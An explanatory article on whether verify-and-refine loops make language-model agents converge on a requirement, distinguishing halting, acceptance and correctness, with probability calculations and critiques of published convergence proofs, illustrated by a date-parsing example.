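# Whether verify-and-refine loops make a language-model agent converge on a fixed requirement

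## What a verify-and-refine loop is and what convergence can mean

In a verify-and-refine loop, a language model attempts a task and a checker tests the attempt against a requirement. If the checker rejects the attempt, the model receives the findings and tries again. Programmers use these loops mostly for code, where a test suite can do the checking, but the same method can be used for proofs, plans and written answers. People who build these loops often say that they converge, a word with at least five meanings in this literature. Under most of those meanings, a loop can converge and still produce wrong work.

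### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software chooses one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software should always choose the most likely token, and *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes that this makes the output repeatable, at least in theory.

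In practice, a model can give different responses to the same prompt even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports 80 different texts from sending one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. All 1,000 texts agreed for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The researchers traced the differences to the way servers process many users' requests together in batches. The batch size changes with the load, which changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computer arithmetic rounds at each step, a different order can give a slightly different sum and occasionally a different most-likely token. When the researchers used routines that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

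On most services, a model's answer to a task is a random draw, so the model has a success probability *p* on that task, the chance that one fresh attempt is correct.

A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program carries out the actions specified in the text. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which the program sends the model its instructions and the task, and the model replies with tool calls, which are structured requests for actions such as reading a file or running a command. The program executes the calls and returns the results, and the model either calls more tools or gives a final answer.

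Everything the model has written and every result it has received stays in its context, the text from which it computes the next token, so a small early difference can change everything that follows. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 agent runs on a benchmark of 500 real software bugs. Runs of the same agent on the same bug usually diverged within the first few percent of tokens and ended in different repair strategies. Across ten repetitions of an identical set-up, the best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not eliminate this variation.

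### The loop and a small example

In outline the loop looks like this:

```
work = attempt(task)
for round = 1 to N:
    verdict, feedback = check(work)
    if verdict is "accept":
        return work, "accepted"
    if round < N:
        work = revise(task, work, feedback)
return work, "not accepted"
```

A round is one attempt or revision followed by one check, and may contain dozens of tool calls. The checker, called a verifier in many papers, can be a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person.

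Take an agent that must repair a function for parsing dates. The written requirement is that, for any string of the form DD/MM/YYYY that names a real calendar date, the function returns that date as YYYY-MM-DD, and that for any other string it raises an error. The broken function reads the month first, in the American way. Three tests make up the checker:

- 25/12/2025 must give 2025-12-25.
- 05/05/2025 must give 2025-05-05.
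- 31/02/2025 must raise an error.

The broken function already passes two of the tests. The fifth of May is written the same way whether the day or the month comes first, and 31/02/2025 raises an error because the function takes 31 as the month. Only the Christmas Day test fails, because there is no month 25, and the model receives that failure as feedback.

### Fresh retries and revisions

The loop can use its second round in two ways. The first is a fresh retry, which discards the last attempt and sends the original task again. In the outline above, `attempt(task)` replaces `revise(task, work, feedback)`. The model writes a new function from the requirement, without feedback that the Christmas Day case failed. If nothing else has changed, the new function's chance of being correct is again *p*.

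A revision rewrites the last attempt using the feedback, and two probabilities describe its effect. The repair probability *r* is the chance that one revision makes incorrect work correct, and the damage probability *d* is the chance that it makes correct work incorrect. Damage matters whenever the loop revises work that was already correct, for instance because the checker wrongly rejected it. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) also distinguish repair loops, which keep rewriting one candidate and can spoil it, from methods that choose among independent candidates and leave each one unchanged.

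Fresh retries take advantage of the model's randomness. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average single run, but 52.9% in at least one of five attempts. Achieving the higher rate in practice requires a reliable way to pick out the successful attempt. Revisions use feedback, but they fill the context with failed attempts. Anthropic advises users of its coding agent, Claude Code, to clear the session and start again with a better prompt if they have corrected the agent more than twice on the same issue. This kind of retry carries over what the user has learned. The advice is based on the company's experience, not on a controlled comparison.

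### Five claims under one name

Someone who says that a loop converges may be claiming any of the following.

1. Halting: the loop ends after a finite number of rounds.
2. Settling: the output stops changing from one round to the next.
3. Acceptance: the checker passes the work.
4. Correctness at halt: the work that the loop returns meets the requirement.
5. Limiting share: across many runs, the share whose current work is correct approaches a fixed value as the rounds go on.

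Halting is the easiest to guarantee, since a counter is enough. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) proves it for a loop in which one model drafts an answer and another criticises it. The counter rises by one each round, and the last stopping clause fires at the limit regardless of what else has happened. The proof doesn't depend on the drafts, so it guarantees nothing about their quality. With a limit of five rounds, the date-parsing agent can produce five functions that all fail on Christmas Day, and the loop will still halt and return the fifth.

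Settling concerns only the text. Shrivastava measures it by turning each draft into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and stopping when successive lists stay close together for two rounds. An earlier version of the project made the stronger claim that each update was a contraction, meaning that it brings any two starting points closer together, so repeated updates lead to a single fixed point. Shrivastava withdrew that claim because no one has proved that language-model generation has this property. Even perfect settling would not help the date parser if the model concluded that the test was mistaken and the function was fine. The model could then return the same month-first code in rounds three, four and five, and the code would still fail on the Christmas Day date.

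A loop can accept a function that still fails the requirement, even though acceptance looks much closer to what the user wants. Suppose the model responds to the failed test by adding a fallback, so that the function reads the day first if reading the month first gives no valid date. Christmas Day now parses, the other two tests still pass, and the loop accepts the function and returns it. But 03/04/2025, which is the third of April under the requirement, is still read as the fourth of March. The function misreads every date whose day is 12 or lower and differs from the month. These dates make up 132 of the 365 days in an ordinary year.

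Correctness at halt is the claim users usually care about, and it is the hardest to observe. Wu and colleagues represent the validity of each version of the work as a hidden variable, separate from the checker's votes. They point out that in actual use the decision to stop can depend only on the votes and the rest of the visible record. A checker can reject valid work as well as accept invalid work. If a typo in the test suite gave 2025-12-24 as the expected date for Christmas Day, the checker would reject a correct parser until the rounds ran out.

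A limiting share describes a population of runs and does not determine whether any one run is correct. Suppose many copies of the date-parsing agent keep revising forever, regardless of the checker's result, with *r* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.1. The share of correct runs approaches 75% from any starting share. At 75%, each round of revisions repairs 0.3 of the incorrect quarter and breaks 0.1 of the correct three quarters. Both amount to 7.5% of all runs, so the share stays constant. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) uses "convergence" in this sense. The share has a limit, but individual runs keep switching between right and wrong, and about a quarter of them are wrong in any late round.

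### Markov chains, absorbing states and "almost surely"

That last calculation treats the loop as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. The chain has two states, Incorrect and Correct. From Incorrect, it moves to Correct with probability 0.3 and stays put with probability 0.7. From Correct, it moves to Incorrect with probability 0.1 and stays put with probability 0.9. If these probabilities stay the same from round to round, the process is stationary.

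If the loop stops as soon as the work is correct, which requires a checker that never makes mistakes, the arrow from Correct to Incorrect disappears, and the only arrow left on Correct leads back to it with probability 1. Correct is then an absorbing state, meaning that the process never leaves it after entering it. A run that starts in Incorrect is still there after *n* revisions with probability 0.7ⁿ, which is 17% after five revisions, 2.8% after ten, and approaches zero as *n* grows. Given unlimited revisions, the loop reaches Correct almost surely, meaning with probability 1. An endless string of failures is still conceivable, but its probability is zero.

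In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind for a chain that passes through four stages of work to a single absorbing state called Verified. A chain can have more than one absorbing state, though, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) models agent runs with two, task success and fatal failure. In that model, an agent that is almost certain to reach an absorbing state may still have a large chance of failing. The paper also tests whether recorded runs fit a Markov chain at all. There is reason to doubt that they do when an agent's context holds every failure so far, because the same faulty function may then have a different chance of being fixed in round eight than in round two.

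### From Self-Refine to coding agents

The practice took shape in 2023. In Self-Refine, Madaan and colleagues had a language model criticise its own output and then revise it. In Reflexion, Shinn and colleagues had an agent write down what had gone wrong and keep the note for later attempts. Wu and colleagues recount that follow-up studies found that, without a reliable outside signal, models could miss their own errors and make correct answers wrong.

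Developers of coding agents now build the loop into their products and urge users to supply an outside check. OpenAI added a `/goal` command to its agent Codex on 30 April 2026, according to *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem* (Vaughan, 2026). The user states an outcome and the evidence that would prove it, and Codex keeps working across turns. According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, the model may mark the goal complete only after comparing it with concrete evidence such as test output or logs. A run can also end because the user pauses or clears it, Codex needs the user's input, or the budget runs out. OpenAI warns that reaching the budget is not the same as completing the objective, or, in the terms above, that halting is not the same as acceptance.

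Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) defines loops as "agents repeating cycles of work until a stop condition is met". Claude Code has a `/goal` command that uses a second, smaller model as the evaluator. Anthropic explains that after each turn the evaluator reads the user's condition and the conversation so far, then returns one of three verdicts: not yet met, met, or impossible. It does not run commands or open files. For the date parser, a user might write "all tests in the date suite pass". A verdict of "met" would show only that the evaluator had read something in the transcript that looked like a passing test run. For the verdict to mean that the parser meets the requirement, the transcript must reflect what the tests really did and the tests must cover the requirement. The parser with the fallback has an accurate transcript, but its tests do not cover the requirement.

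The user can limit the run by adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. A verdict of "met" may then mean only that the turns have run out, with the tests still failing. The evaluator judges this clause from the conversation too, whereas Shrivastava's halting proof relies on a counter that no model can overrule. For a stricter check, users can attach a script that runs the tests and blocks Claude from ending its turn until they pass. But after eight consecutive blocks, Claude Code overrides the script and ends the turn even though the tests still fail.

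### Questions to put to a convergence claim

A claim that an agent converges on its specification could mean any of the five claims. Dantas and colleagues, for example, prove acceptance, meaning that the loop reaches the state called Verified. Whether the verified program does what its user needed depends on which properties the verifier checked.

Their proof assumes that every attempt at a stage succeeds with some probability δ above zero. The 90,000 supporting trials are simulations of the chain, so they do not test whether a real model behaves that way. For other loops, the doubtful assumption may be that revisions never damage correct work, that the checker makes no mistakes, or that the files and tests don't change while the agent works.

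The four-stage chain takes at most 4/δ rounds on average, which is 40 when δ is 0.1, though individual runs can take longer. Convergence "almost surely" doesn't specify any number of rounds. With a perfect checker, independent fresh attempts reach correct work almost surely whether *p* is 0.3 or 0.001, but the chance of reaching it within ten rounds is 97% in the first case and 1% in the second.

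## What can be proved when the checker is perfect

A perfect checker accepts work exactly when the work meets the requirement, so the loop stops at the first correct attempt and returns it. If the rounds run out first, the loop reports "not accepted", and the user knows that the work is wrong. The number of rounds needed depends on the model's chance of success, which is assumed constant in the simplest case.

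### One task with a constant success probability

Suppose the date-parsing agent has a perfect checker in place of its three tests. Suppose also that it makes a fresh attempt each round, which succeeds with probability *p* whatever happened in earlier rounds. The probability that the first *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For any fixed *p* above zero, this approaches zero as *n* grows, so the loop eventually reaches a correct function with probability 1.

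Let *E* be the expected number of rounds until one succeeds. The loop always uses the first round. With probability 1 − *p* that round fails, and the agent is back where it started, with *E* more rounds expected. So *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*. The number of rounds has a geometric distribution.

With *p* = 0.2 the mean is 5 rounds, but 33% of runs are still unfinished after 5 rounds and 10.7% after 10. Finishing 99% of runs takes 21 rounds, the smallest *n* for which 0.8ⁿ is at most 0.01. A run that has failed ten times still needs five more rounds on average, the same as at the start, because under these assumptions past failures don't change the odds.

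The formula changes only slightly for revisions. If the first attempt succeeds with probability *p* and each later revision repairs the work with probability *r*, the chance of being unfinished after *n* rounds is (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻¹, and the mean number of rounds is 1 + (1 − *p*)/*r*. With *p* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.3, the mean is 3.7 rounds, and 3.2% of runs remain unfinished after ten. The damage probability *d* doesn't appear because a loop with a perfect checker never revises correct work.

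The guarantee doesn't require a constant probability of success. If each attempt has at least some fixed chance ε > 0 of succeeding, whatever happened in earlier attempts, then the chance of *n* failures in a row is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ and the mean number of attempts needed is at most 1/ε. Whether a real model meets this condition is an empirical question.

### Several stages in a row

Many tasks consist of stages that each have their own check. If the loop retries each stage until it passes and never returns to it, the total number of rounds is the sum of the rounds spent on each stage. A stage that passes with probability *p* on each try takes 1/*p* rounds on average, so *n* such stages take *n*/*p*.

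Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove how much such checks can reduce the number of model calls. They construct tasks of *n* dependent steps in which a wrong step leaves no sign of the error in later steps. Without a checker, the agent has to sample each step repeatedly until it can trust the result. The more steps there are, the more reliable each one must be, so for a fixed overall reliability the number of calls grows in proportion to *n* log *n*. With a perfect check at every step, it grows in proportion to *n*.

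*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes two ways a staged loop with a limit on attempts can fail. It can use up its attempts at some stage, or it can accept an incorrect result and build on it. Allowing more attempts reduces only the risk of running out. A perfect checker removes the risk of accepting an incorrect result, so the formulas in this section contain only waiting times.

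Dantas and colleagues apply this reasoning to formal verification, in which software tries to prove mathematically that a program has certain properties. Their pipeline has four stages:

- CodeGen: the model writes the code or its formal specification.
- Compilation: a compiler checks that the code is well formed.
- InvariantSynth: the system looks for loop invariants, statements that stay true on every pass through a loop and so allow a proof about the loop without tracing each pass.
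- SMTSolving: an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once, searches for a violation of the required properties.

From each stage, the process moves to the next with probability δ and otherwise stays where it is. After the fourth stage, it enters the absorbing state Verified. Every stage has a path to Verified with positive probability (from the first stage, four successes in a row have probability δ⁴). Because the chain has finitely many states, this implies that the process reaches Verified almost surely. The number of steps spent in each stage is geometric with mean 1/δ, so the mean total over four stages is 4/δ.

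A second method gives the same mean. Let *Q* be the matrix of probabilities of moving among the four unfinished stages, and let *I* be the identity matrix. The matrix (*I* − *Q*)⁻¹ gives the expected number of rounds at each stage before absorption. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* credits this "fundamental matrix" to Kemeny and Snell and uses it to calculate agents' reliability. For the four-stage chain, each of the four entries in the first row is 1/δ, so the row adds up to 4/δ. At δ = 0.5, the pipeline takes 8 rounds on average.

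### What the four-stage theorem assumes

The theorem uses a single δ for every stage and every round, but a model is unlikely to be equally good at writing code that compiles and finding a loop invariant. *Tail bounds for sums of geometric and exponential variables* (Janson, 2017) covers unequal stages. The mean is the sum of the separate values 1/*p*ᵢ, and the chance of a very long run falls at roughly the rate of the weakest stage. If three stages succeed 90% of the time and one succeeds 20% of the time, the mean is 8.3 rounds. Putting the average probability, 0.725, into 4/δ gives only 5.5. Using the lowest probability gives 20, a safe but loose upper bound.

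The theorem also assumes that the chain has no memory, so a stage's earlier failures have no effect on its next attempt. Dantas and colleagues defend this partly by arguing that a language model is a Markov process because it generates text token by token from a limited context. That description is fair if the state is the entire context, but the chain's five states leave out the context and any failed attempts in it.

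In this model, work never returns to an earlier stage. In practice, a failed proof may show that the code itself is wrong, and then the agent has to rewrite it. In the extreme case, where any failure sends the work back to CodeGen, the pipeline needs four successes in a row. The loop still succeeds almost surely, but the mean number of rounds rises from 8 to 30 at δ = 0.5 and from 40 to 11,110 at δ = 0.1.

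Almost sure success requires that the run can end only in Verified. Suppose each attempt also has a 2% chance of ending the run, for instance because the agent deletes a file it cannot recover. The chance of passing a stage before that happens is δ/(δ + 0.02). Over four stages, the chance of ever reaching Verified is 85% at δ = 0.5 and 48% at δ = 0.1, however many rounds the user allows.

The last assumption is that the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts incorrect work. The algebra would be the same without this assumption, because δ is just the chance of moving forward, but soundness is needed to read "Verified" as "correct". In their introduction, Dantas and colleagues say the guarantee requires that the program terminate and that the verifier check all reachable states, but the theorem itself omits this condition. Some verification methods explore a program only to a fixed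 depth, so a pass from them does not automatically meet it.

### Two errors in the mathematics

The theorem's mean of 4/δ is correct, but Dantas and colleagues also print a different formula, (4 − 3δ)/δ, and call it the exact expected number of steps. At δ = 1, where every attempt succeeds, this formula gives 1 step, although four stages need 4. It equals the expected number of failures plus one, so it leaves out three of the four successful rounds. In their simulation at δ = 0.5, the average was 8.012 rounds, which is close to the theorem's 8, while the other formula gives 5.

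The second error is more serious because it affects timeouts. According to the theorem, the chance of needing more than *k* rounds is at most α(1 − δ)ᵏ, where α is a constant that measures the size of the fundamental matrix. This also fails at δ = 1, where the bound is zero for every *k* ≥ 1. No run should then take more than one round, but every run takes four.

At less extreme values, the exact probability is easy to calculate. A run is unfinished after *k* rounds if those rounds contained at most three successes:

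```
P(more than k rounds) = sum for j = 0 to 3 of C(k, j) × δ^j × (1 − δ)^(k − j)
```

C(*k*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* of the *k* rounds succeeded. At δ = 0.5, all 1,048,576 sequences of 20 successes and failures are equally likely. One of them has no successes, 20 have one, 190 have two and 1,140 have three, so 1,351 sequences are unfinished, a probability of 0.00129. The paper does not specify how to measure the matrix. The largest row sum, the most generous of the usual choices, gives α = 8 and a bound of 8 in 1,048,576, or about 0.000008. The true probability is 169 times that bound.

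A larger constant would not fix the formula, because the number of ways to have at most three successes in *k* rounds grows roughly as *k*³/6 and eventually exceeds any fixed α. After 40 rounds, 10,701 sequences are unfinished, while the bound is still 8.

The mistake in the proof is to bound the size of *Q*ᵏ by (1 − δ)ᵏ because 1 − δ is the largest eigenvalue of *Q*. The largest eigenvalue determines how fast the powers of a matrix shrink in the long run, but it doesn't cap their size at a given *k*. After three rounds, for example, no run can have left the four stages, so the first row of *Q*³ still adds up to 1. The decay is still exponential, and a bound with a slightly slower rate, such as 0.6ᵏ when δ is 0.5, holds with a large enough constant.

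The table shows what would happen if someone set a timeout from the published bound, again with α = 4/δ, expecting 99% of runs to finish. All figures are exact calculations for the four-stage chain.

| δ | Mean rounds | Runs that exceed the mean | Rounds needed for 99% | Rounds for 99% under the published bound | Runs still unfinished at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 42% | 97 | 79 | 3.8% |
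| 0.3 | 13.3 | 42% | 30 | 21 | 8.6% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 36% | 17 | 10 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 26% | 9 | 4 | 59% |

The error is worst for capable models. At δ = 0.8, the bound suggests a timeout of four rounds, which a run can meet only if it never fails.

The third column of the table also shows that between a quarter and about two fifths of runs exceed the mean of 4/δ at the values listed, so Dantas and colleagues are wrong to describe it as "a hard limit on computational costs".

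### What 90,000 simulated trials confirm

Dantas and colleagues tested the theorem with 10,000 trials at each of nine values of δ, from 0.1 to 0.9. In each trial, the program added four random numbers drawn from a geometric distribution, without using a language model or a verifier. All 90,000 trials took about 0.10 seconds of processor time.

The simulated averages agreed closely with 4/δ, and the 99th percentiles at the four values of δ in the table were 97, 30, 17 and 9, exactly matching the binomial sum. These results confirm that the program draws its numbers correctly and that four waits averaging 1/δ each total 4/δ on average. They could also have exposed the faulty tail bound, which implies that 99% of runs finish within 10 rounds at δ = 0.5, where the simulated 99th percentile was 17.

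The trials draw each wait from the distribution that the theorem assumes, so their results don't depend on whether real language models satisfy the assumptions. This includes the reported 100% success rate. A trial counted as a success if it took no more than 1,000 rounds, and even at δ = 0.1 the chance of exceeding that is below one in 10⁴⁰. Dantas and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the results validate deployment in production. They also treat the fit to a sum of four geometric waits as evidence that verification has four independent stages, although they built those four waits into the trials. Elsewhere in the paper they acknowledge that validation with real models remains future work.

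The values of δ that they present as typical, between 0.36 and 0.88, are real models' scores on other researchers' benchmarks, each for a different task. One of them, 0.479, comes from Baldur, which generates proofs for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. It is the share of theorems that Baldur proved at the first attempt, not the chance that Baldur will prove a particular theorem on its next attempt after failing.

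A real test would start from recorded runs, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes two such checks. One compares a chain whose next step depends only on the current state with a chain that also uses the previous state. If the chain with the longer memory predicts the records better, the simpler chain is inadequate. The other check fits the chain to half of the runs and compares its predicted times to success with the actual times in the other half. So far the method has been tested only in controlled simulations, and tests on raw records from agent benchmarks are still to come.

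### Thompson's guarantee with a limit at each stage

Thompson (2025), in *Managing the Stochastic*, gives a guarantee that rests on a weaker assumption than a constant δ. In his design, a model produces a piece of work and a fixed program called a guard accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the workflow stays at the same stage and adds the guard's feedback to the model's context. After an acceptance, the workflow clears the feedback, resets the retry counter and moves on.

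The assumption is that in every valid context the model has at least a chance ε of passing the guard. With a limit of *R* attempts, the chance of failing a stage is then at most (1 − ε)ᴿ, which approaches zero as *R* grows. Since each of *K* stages succeeds with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᴿ, the whole workflow succeeds with at least that probability raised to the power *K*. Thompson turns this around to find the limit needed for a target reliability *t* (he writes δ for the target, which has nothing to do with the δ above):

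```
R ≥ ln(1 − t^(1/K)) / ln(1 − ε)
```

For four stages, ε = 0.5 and a target of 99%, this gives 8.6, so each stage needs a limit of 9 attempts. The formula is correct, but it guarantees acceptance by the guards, which means correctness only if the guards are perfect.

Thompson calls a model that learns nothing from its failures the worst case, and expects feedback to raise the chance of success on later attempts. But a model misled by its failures would do worse than one that ignores them. The bound holds only because the assumption applies to every context, including those full of failed attempts, and so rules out such a model.

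His experiments with small models show that this exclusion matters. Phi4-Mini solved a caching task in 60% of single attempts. With a floor of 0.6, allowing up to three attempts should have raised that to at least 94%, but the measured rate with retries was 58%. On a password task, StarCoder2 went from no successes in 50 single attempts to 66% with retries and feedback. A first-attempt success rate is therefore a poor estimate of ε, and it can be too high or too low.

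### Setting a budget from measured values

These formulas are useful for planning if the success rate at each stage has been measured and there is some evidence that it holds up across retries. The mean is suited to estimating the total rounds for many runs. One hundred independent tasks at δ = 0.5 need about 800 rounds in total, with a standard deviation of 28, so a limit of 870 rounds would cover roughly 99% of such batches. A timeout for a single run should come from the exact sum, which gives 17 rounds for a 99% chance of finishing.

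All four stages share those 17 rounds. Thompson's rule, with 9 attempts at each stage, reaches the same 99% target but allows up to 36 rounds. Both designs use about 8 rounds on average. The shared limit can be lower because a run that gets through three stages quickly can use the leftover rounds on the fourth, whereas separate limits must each be high enough to cover bad luck at their own stage.

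The estimate of δ needs enough data. Forty successes in 80 attempts give an estimate of 0.5, with a margin of error of about 0.11. If the true value is 0.4, the mean is 10 rounds, and a 17-round timeout leaves 4.6% of runs unfinished instead of the intended 1%. Finishing 99% of runs would take a 22-round timeout.

Dantas and colleagues suggest tracking the recent success rate and clearing the model's context, or raising the temperature, if the rate drops below 0.3. Monitoring makes sense, since δ may drift. However, the variance of the chain's running time is 4(1 − δ)/δ², which falls smoothly as δ rises, so the chain does not have the "phase transition" in predictability near 0.3 that they use to justify the threshold. A user with a fixed number of rounds can instead choose a threshold based on the desired chance of finishing. For a 99% chance, δ has to be at least about 0.3 with 30 rounds,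 or about 0.5 with 17.

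## What the model's attempts must be like

The budgets in the last section assume that the chance of success is the same on every attempt. In practice it varies, because the model may see its earlier failures and because some tasks are much harder than others. The guarantee still holds as long as the chance of success never falls below some fixed level above zero.

### A floor under every attempt

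This minimum chance is the ε of the last section, a fixed number above zero that holds whatever has happened so far. The bound on *n* failures in a row comes from writing their probability as a product:

```
P(first n fail) = P(1st fails)
                × P(2nd fails, given that the 1st failed)
                × ...
                × P(nth fails, given that the first n − 1 failed)
```

Each factor is at most 1 − ε, so the product is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. This way of splitting a probability works for any events, so the attempts don't have to be independent. The date-parsing agent's chance of success might drop from 0.6 to 0.1 after a confusing error message and then recover to 0.4. If it never falls below 0.1, at most 35% of runs are unfinished after 10 rounds and at most 1% after 44.

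The same ε has to work for every round and every history. Requiring only that each attempt has some positive chance is a much weaker condition, because that chance could get smaller every time.

### Chances that stay positive but shrink

Suppose the chance of success in round *k*, after *k* − 1 failures, is 1/(*k* + 1)², or 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The chance of failing in round *k* is then *k*(*k* + 2)/(*k* + 1)². Multiplying these fractions together cancels most of the terms and gives the probability of *n* failures in a row as (*n* + 2)/(2(*n* + 1)). This is 75% after one round, 54.5% after ten and 50.5% after a hundred. It approaches 50% but never falls below it, so half of all runs never succeed, even though every attempt has some chance of success.

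Suppose the chance of success in round *k* is 1/(*k* + 1), which gives 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The probability of *n* failures in a row is then 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × *n*/(*n* + 1) = 1/(*n* + 1). This approaches zero as *n* grows, so a run eventually succeeds with probability 1. But the mean number of rounds is infinite, because it equals the sum of the probabilities that a run is still unfinished after 0, 1, 2, ... rounds, and that sum, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., grows without limit. Half the runs finish in the first round, but it takes 99 rounds for 99% to finish and 999 rounds for 99.9%.

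The two cases differ in the sum of their chances, which is about 0.64 for the first sequence and infinite for the second. As long as no single chance equals 1, eventual success is certain exactly when the sum is infinite.

The theory of random search, in which a program proposes points at random and keeps the best, has used this criterion for decades. *Minimization by Random Search Techniques* (Solis and Wets, 1981) proves convergence under two conditions. The point kept after each round must be at least as good as both the previous point and the new proposal. For any region of positive volume, the probabilities of missing it in successive rounds must multiply to zero. The proposals may depend on everything the search has found so far. The 1/(*k* + 1) sequence meets the second condition for its own target, but the 1/(*k* + 1)² sequence does not.

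Methods that propose points only near the current one generally fail the second condition, and Solis and Wets observe that it is easy to construct a problem on which any of them gets stuck. An agent that keeps patching the same faulty function could get stuck in a similar way.

A fixed floor gives eventual success, and it also determines how many rounds are enough to reach a chosen probability of success. Solis and Wets derive the same (1 − ε)ⁿ bound but warn that people who need random search seldom know a positive value for the floor.

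### The argument that every text is possible

Some people argue that a language model meets the condition automatically. The formula that turns the model's scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero, apart from rounding. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model has some chance of producing any finite text, including a correct date parser. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) state in *Large Language Monkeys* that, with unlimited samples, a model that gives every sequence a non-zero probability will eventually solve every problem. They add that this is practical only if a feasible number of samples is enough.

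For fresh retries from an unchanging prompt, the argument is valid because *p* is the same positive number every time. When the context grows with each failure, a positive chance on each attempt is not enough, as the first sequence above shows. But the argument still holds in theory, because a model with a finite vocabulary and context window can receive only finitely many contexts, and the smallest of finitely many positive chances is positive. That smallest chance is a floor on *p*, but nobody knows its value.

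The probability *p* that an attempt meets the requirement could be extremely small. Suppose that only one 300-token text meets the requirement and that the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5. The chance of producing that text is 0.5³⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹, so the model would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ attempts on average. But most programming tasks have very many correct solutions, and *p* is the sum of all their probabilities. The date parser could have a *p* of 0.3 even if each correct version were about as unlikely as that single text. Knowing only that *p* is above zero doesn't distinguish these cases.

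In practice, *p* can also be exactly zero, because software often samples from a shortened list of tokens. Top-K sampling keeps only the K most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold, such as 0.95. Suppose the model assigns 97% to the month and 3% to the day at the point where the function sets the date format. Nucleus sampling at 0.95 then removes the day. If every attempt passes through that point and none corrects the order later, the loop will never produce a correct parser. Temperature zero is even more restrictive, because it leaves only one token at each step.

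### A convergence proof for network management

In *On the Convergence of Large Language Model Optimizer for Black-Box Network Management*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) claim to prove that a language-model loop reaches the best possible solution almost surely. In one of their tasks, the model chooses the transmission power of three radio links. Each prompt shows five earlier settings with their measured rewards, and the model must propose five new ones. An "elitist" version of the loop shows the five best settings so far, while another version shows the five most recent.

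Lee and colleagues assume that settings have a fixed number of digits, so the contents of the prompt form a Markov chain with finitely many states. In the elitist version, the chain never moves to a worse state. It therefore reaches the optimum almost surely if it can get there from every other state.

That proviso is the condition from the start of this section, and the proof doesn't establish it. Lee and colleagues infer it from the fact that the chain never moves to a worse state. But a model that only repeats the five settings it was shown would never move to a worse state either, and it would never improve. For the version that shows recent settings, they say in the appendix only that the probability of generating any state is "generally positive".

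Truncated sampling could make the best setting unreachable, because the paper's formula gives excluded tokens a probability of zero. Lee and colleagues assume that the shortened list contains the relevant tokens, because a model that understands the instructions will favour numbers. But there are 1,000 three-digit tokens, and the ones needed for the best setting may not make the list. If the optimum is always reachable, as they assume, the finite number of states does guarantee a lower bound above zero on the probability of reaching it, but the paper gives no value for that bound.

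According to the theorem, the version that shows recent settings is also not guaranteed to find the optimum. This is true of the prompt, which can lose a good setting after the algorithm finds it. However, the algorithm separately stores the best setting it has found and returns that one. If every state really has a positive probability, this version will also find the optimum almost surely, and the algorithm will keep it.

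The experiments are stronger evidence that the method finds good settings quickly than that it is certain to find the best one. With five copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo working in parallel, the elitist version reached 98% of a conventional optimizer's performance by round 20. Each of the three powers could take 1,000 values, which makes a billion possible settings, so a positive chance of guessing the best one would have contributed almost nothing in 20 rounds. The result must come from the model's use of the rewards. A version that showed the model the most recent settings instead of the best ones did worse than uniformly random guessing.

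Lee and colleagues also measured how fast the elitist version closed the gap to the conventional optimizer. With one copy of a smaller model, Falcon3-7B, the gap shrank by about 1.3% per round, so a tenfold reduction would take about 175 rounds. With five copies, it shrank by about 6% per round. These figures are based on average rewards, so they don't measure the chance of meeting a fixed requirement.

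### When variety helps

Varied attempts help when the model's most likely answer is wrong and hurt when it is right. For example, a function's correctness might depend on a single token with two candidates, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1. A temperature of *T* raises the odds between them to the power 1/*T*, so lower temperatures increase the more likely token's advantage.

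| Temperature | Likelier token wrong: correct in one attempt | Likelier token wrong: correct within ten | Likelier token right: correct in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 84% | 84% |
| 1 | 40% | 99.4% | 60% |

With a perfect checker and ten rounds, temperature 1 is the safer choice here. If the likelier token is right, the loop takes 1.7 rounds on average at temperature 1 and one round at temperature 0, but temperature 0 never succeeds if that token is wrong.

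A whole program involves many decisions, and the temperature affects all of them. Suppose a function depends on 100 decisions, and at temperature 1 the model has a 99.9% chance of getting each one right. It then gets all of them right in 90% of attempts. If raising the temperature to 1.5 lowers the chance for each decision to 99%, the whole function is right in only 37% of attempts. A temperature high enough to stop the model from repeating one mistake can introduce many new ones.

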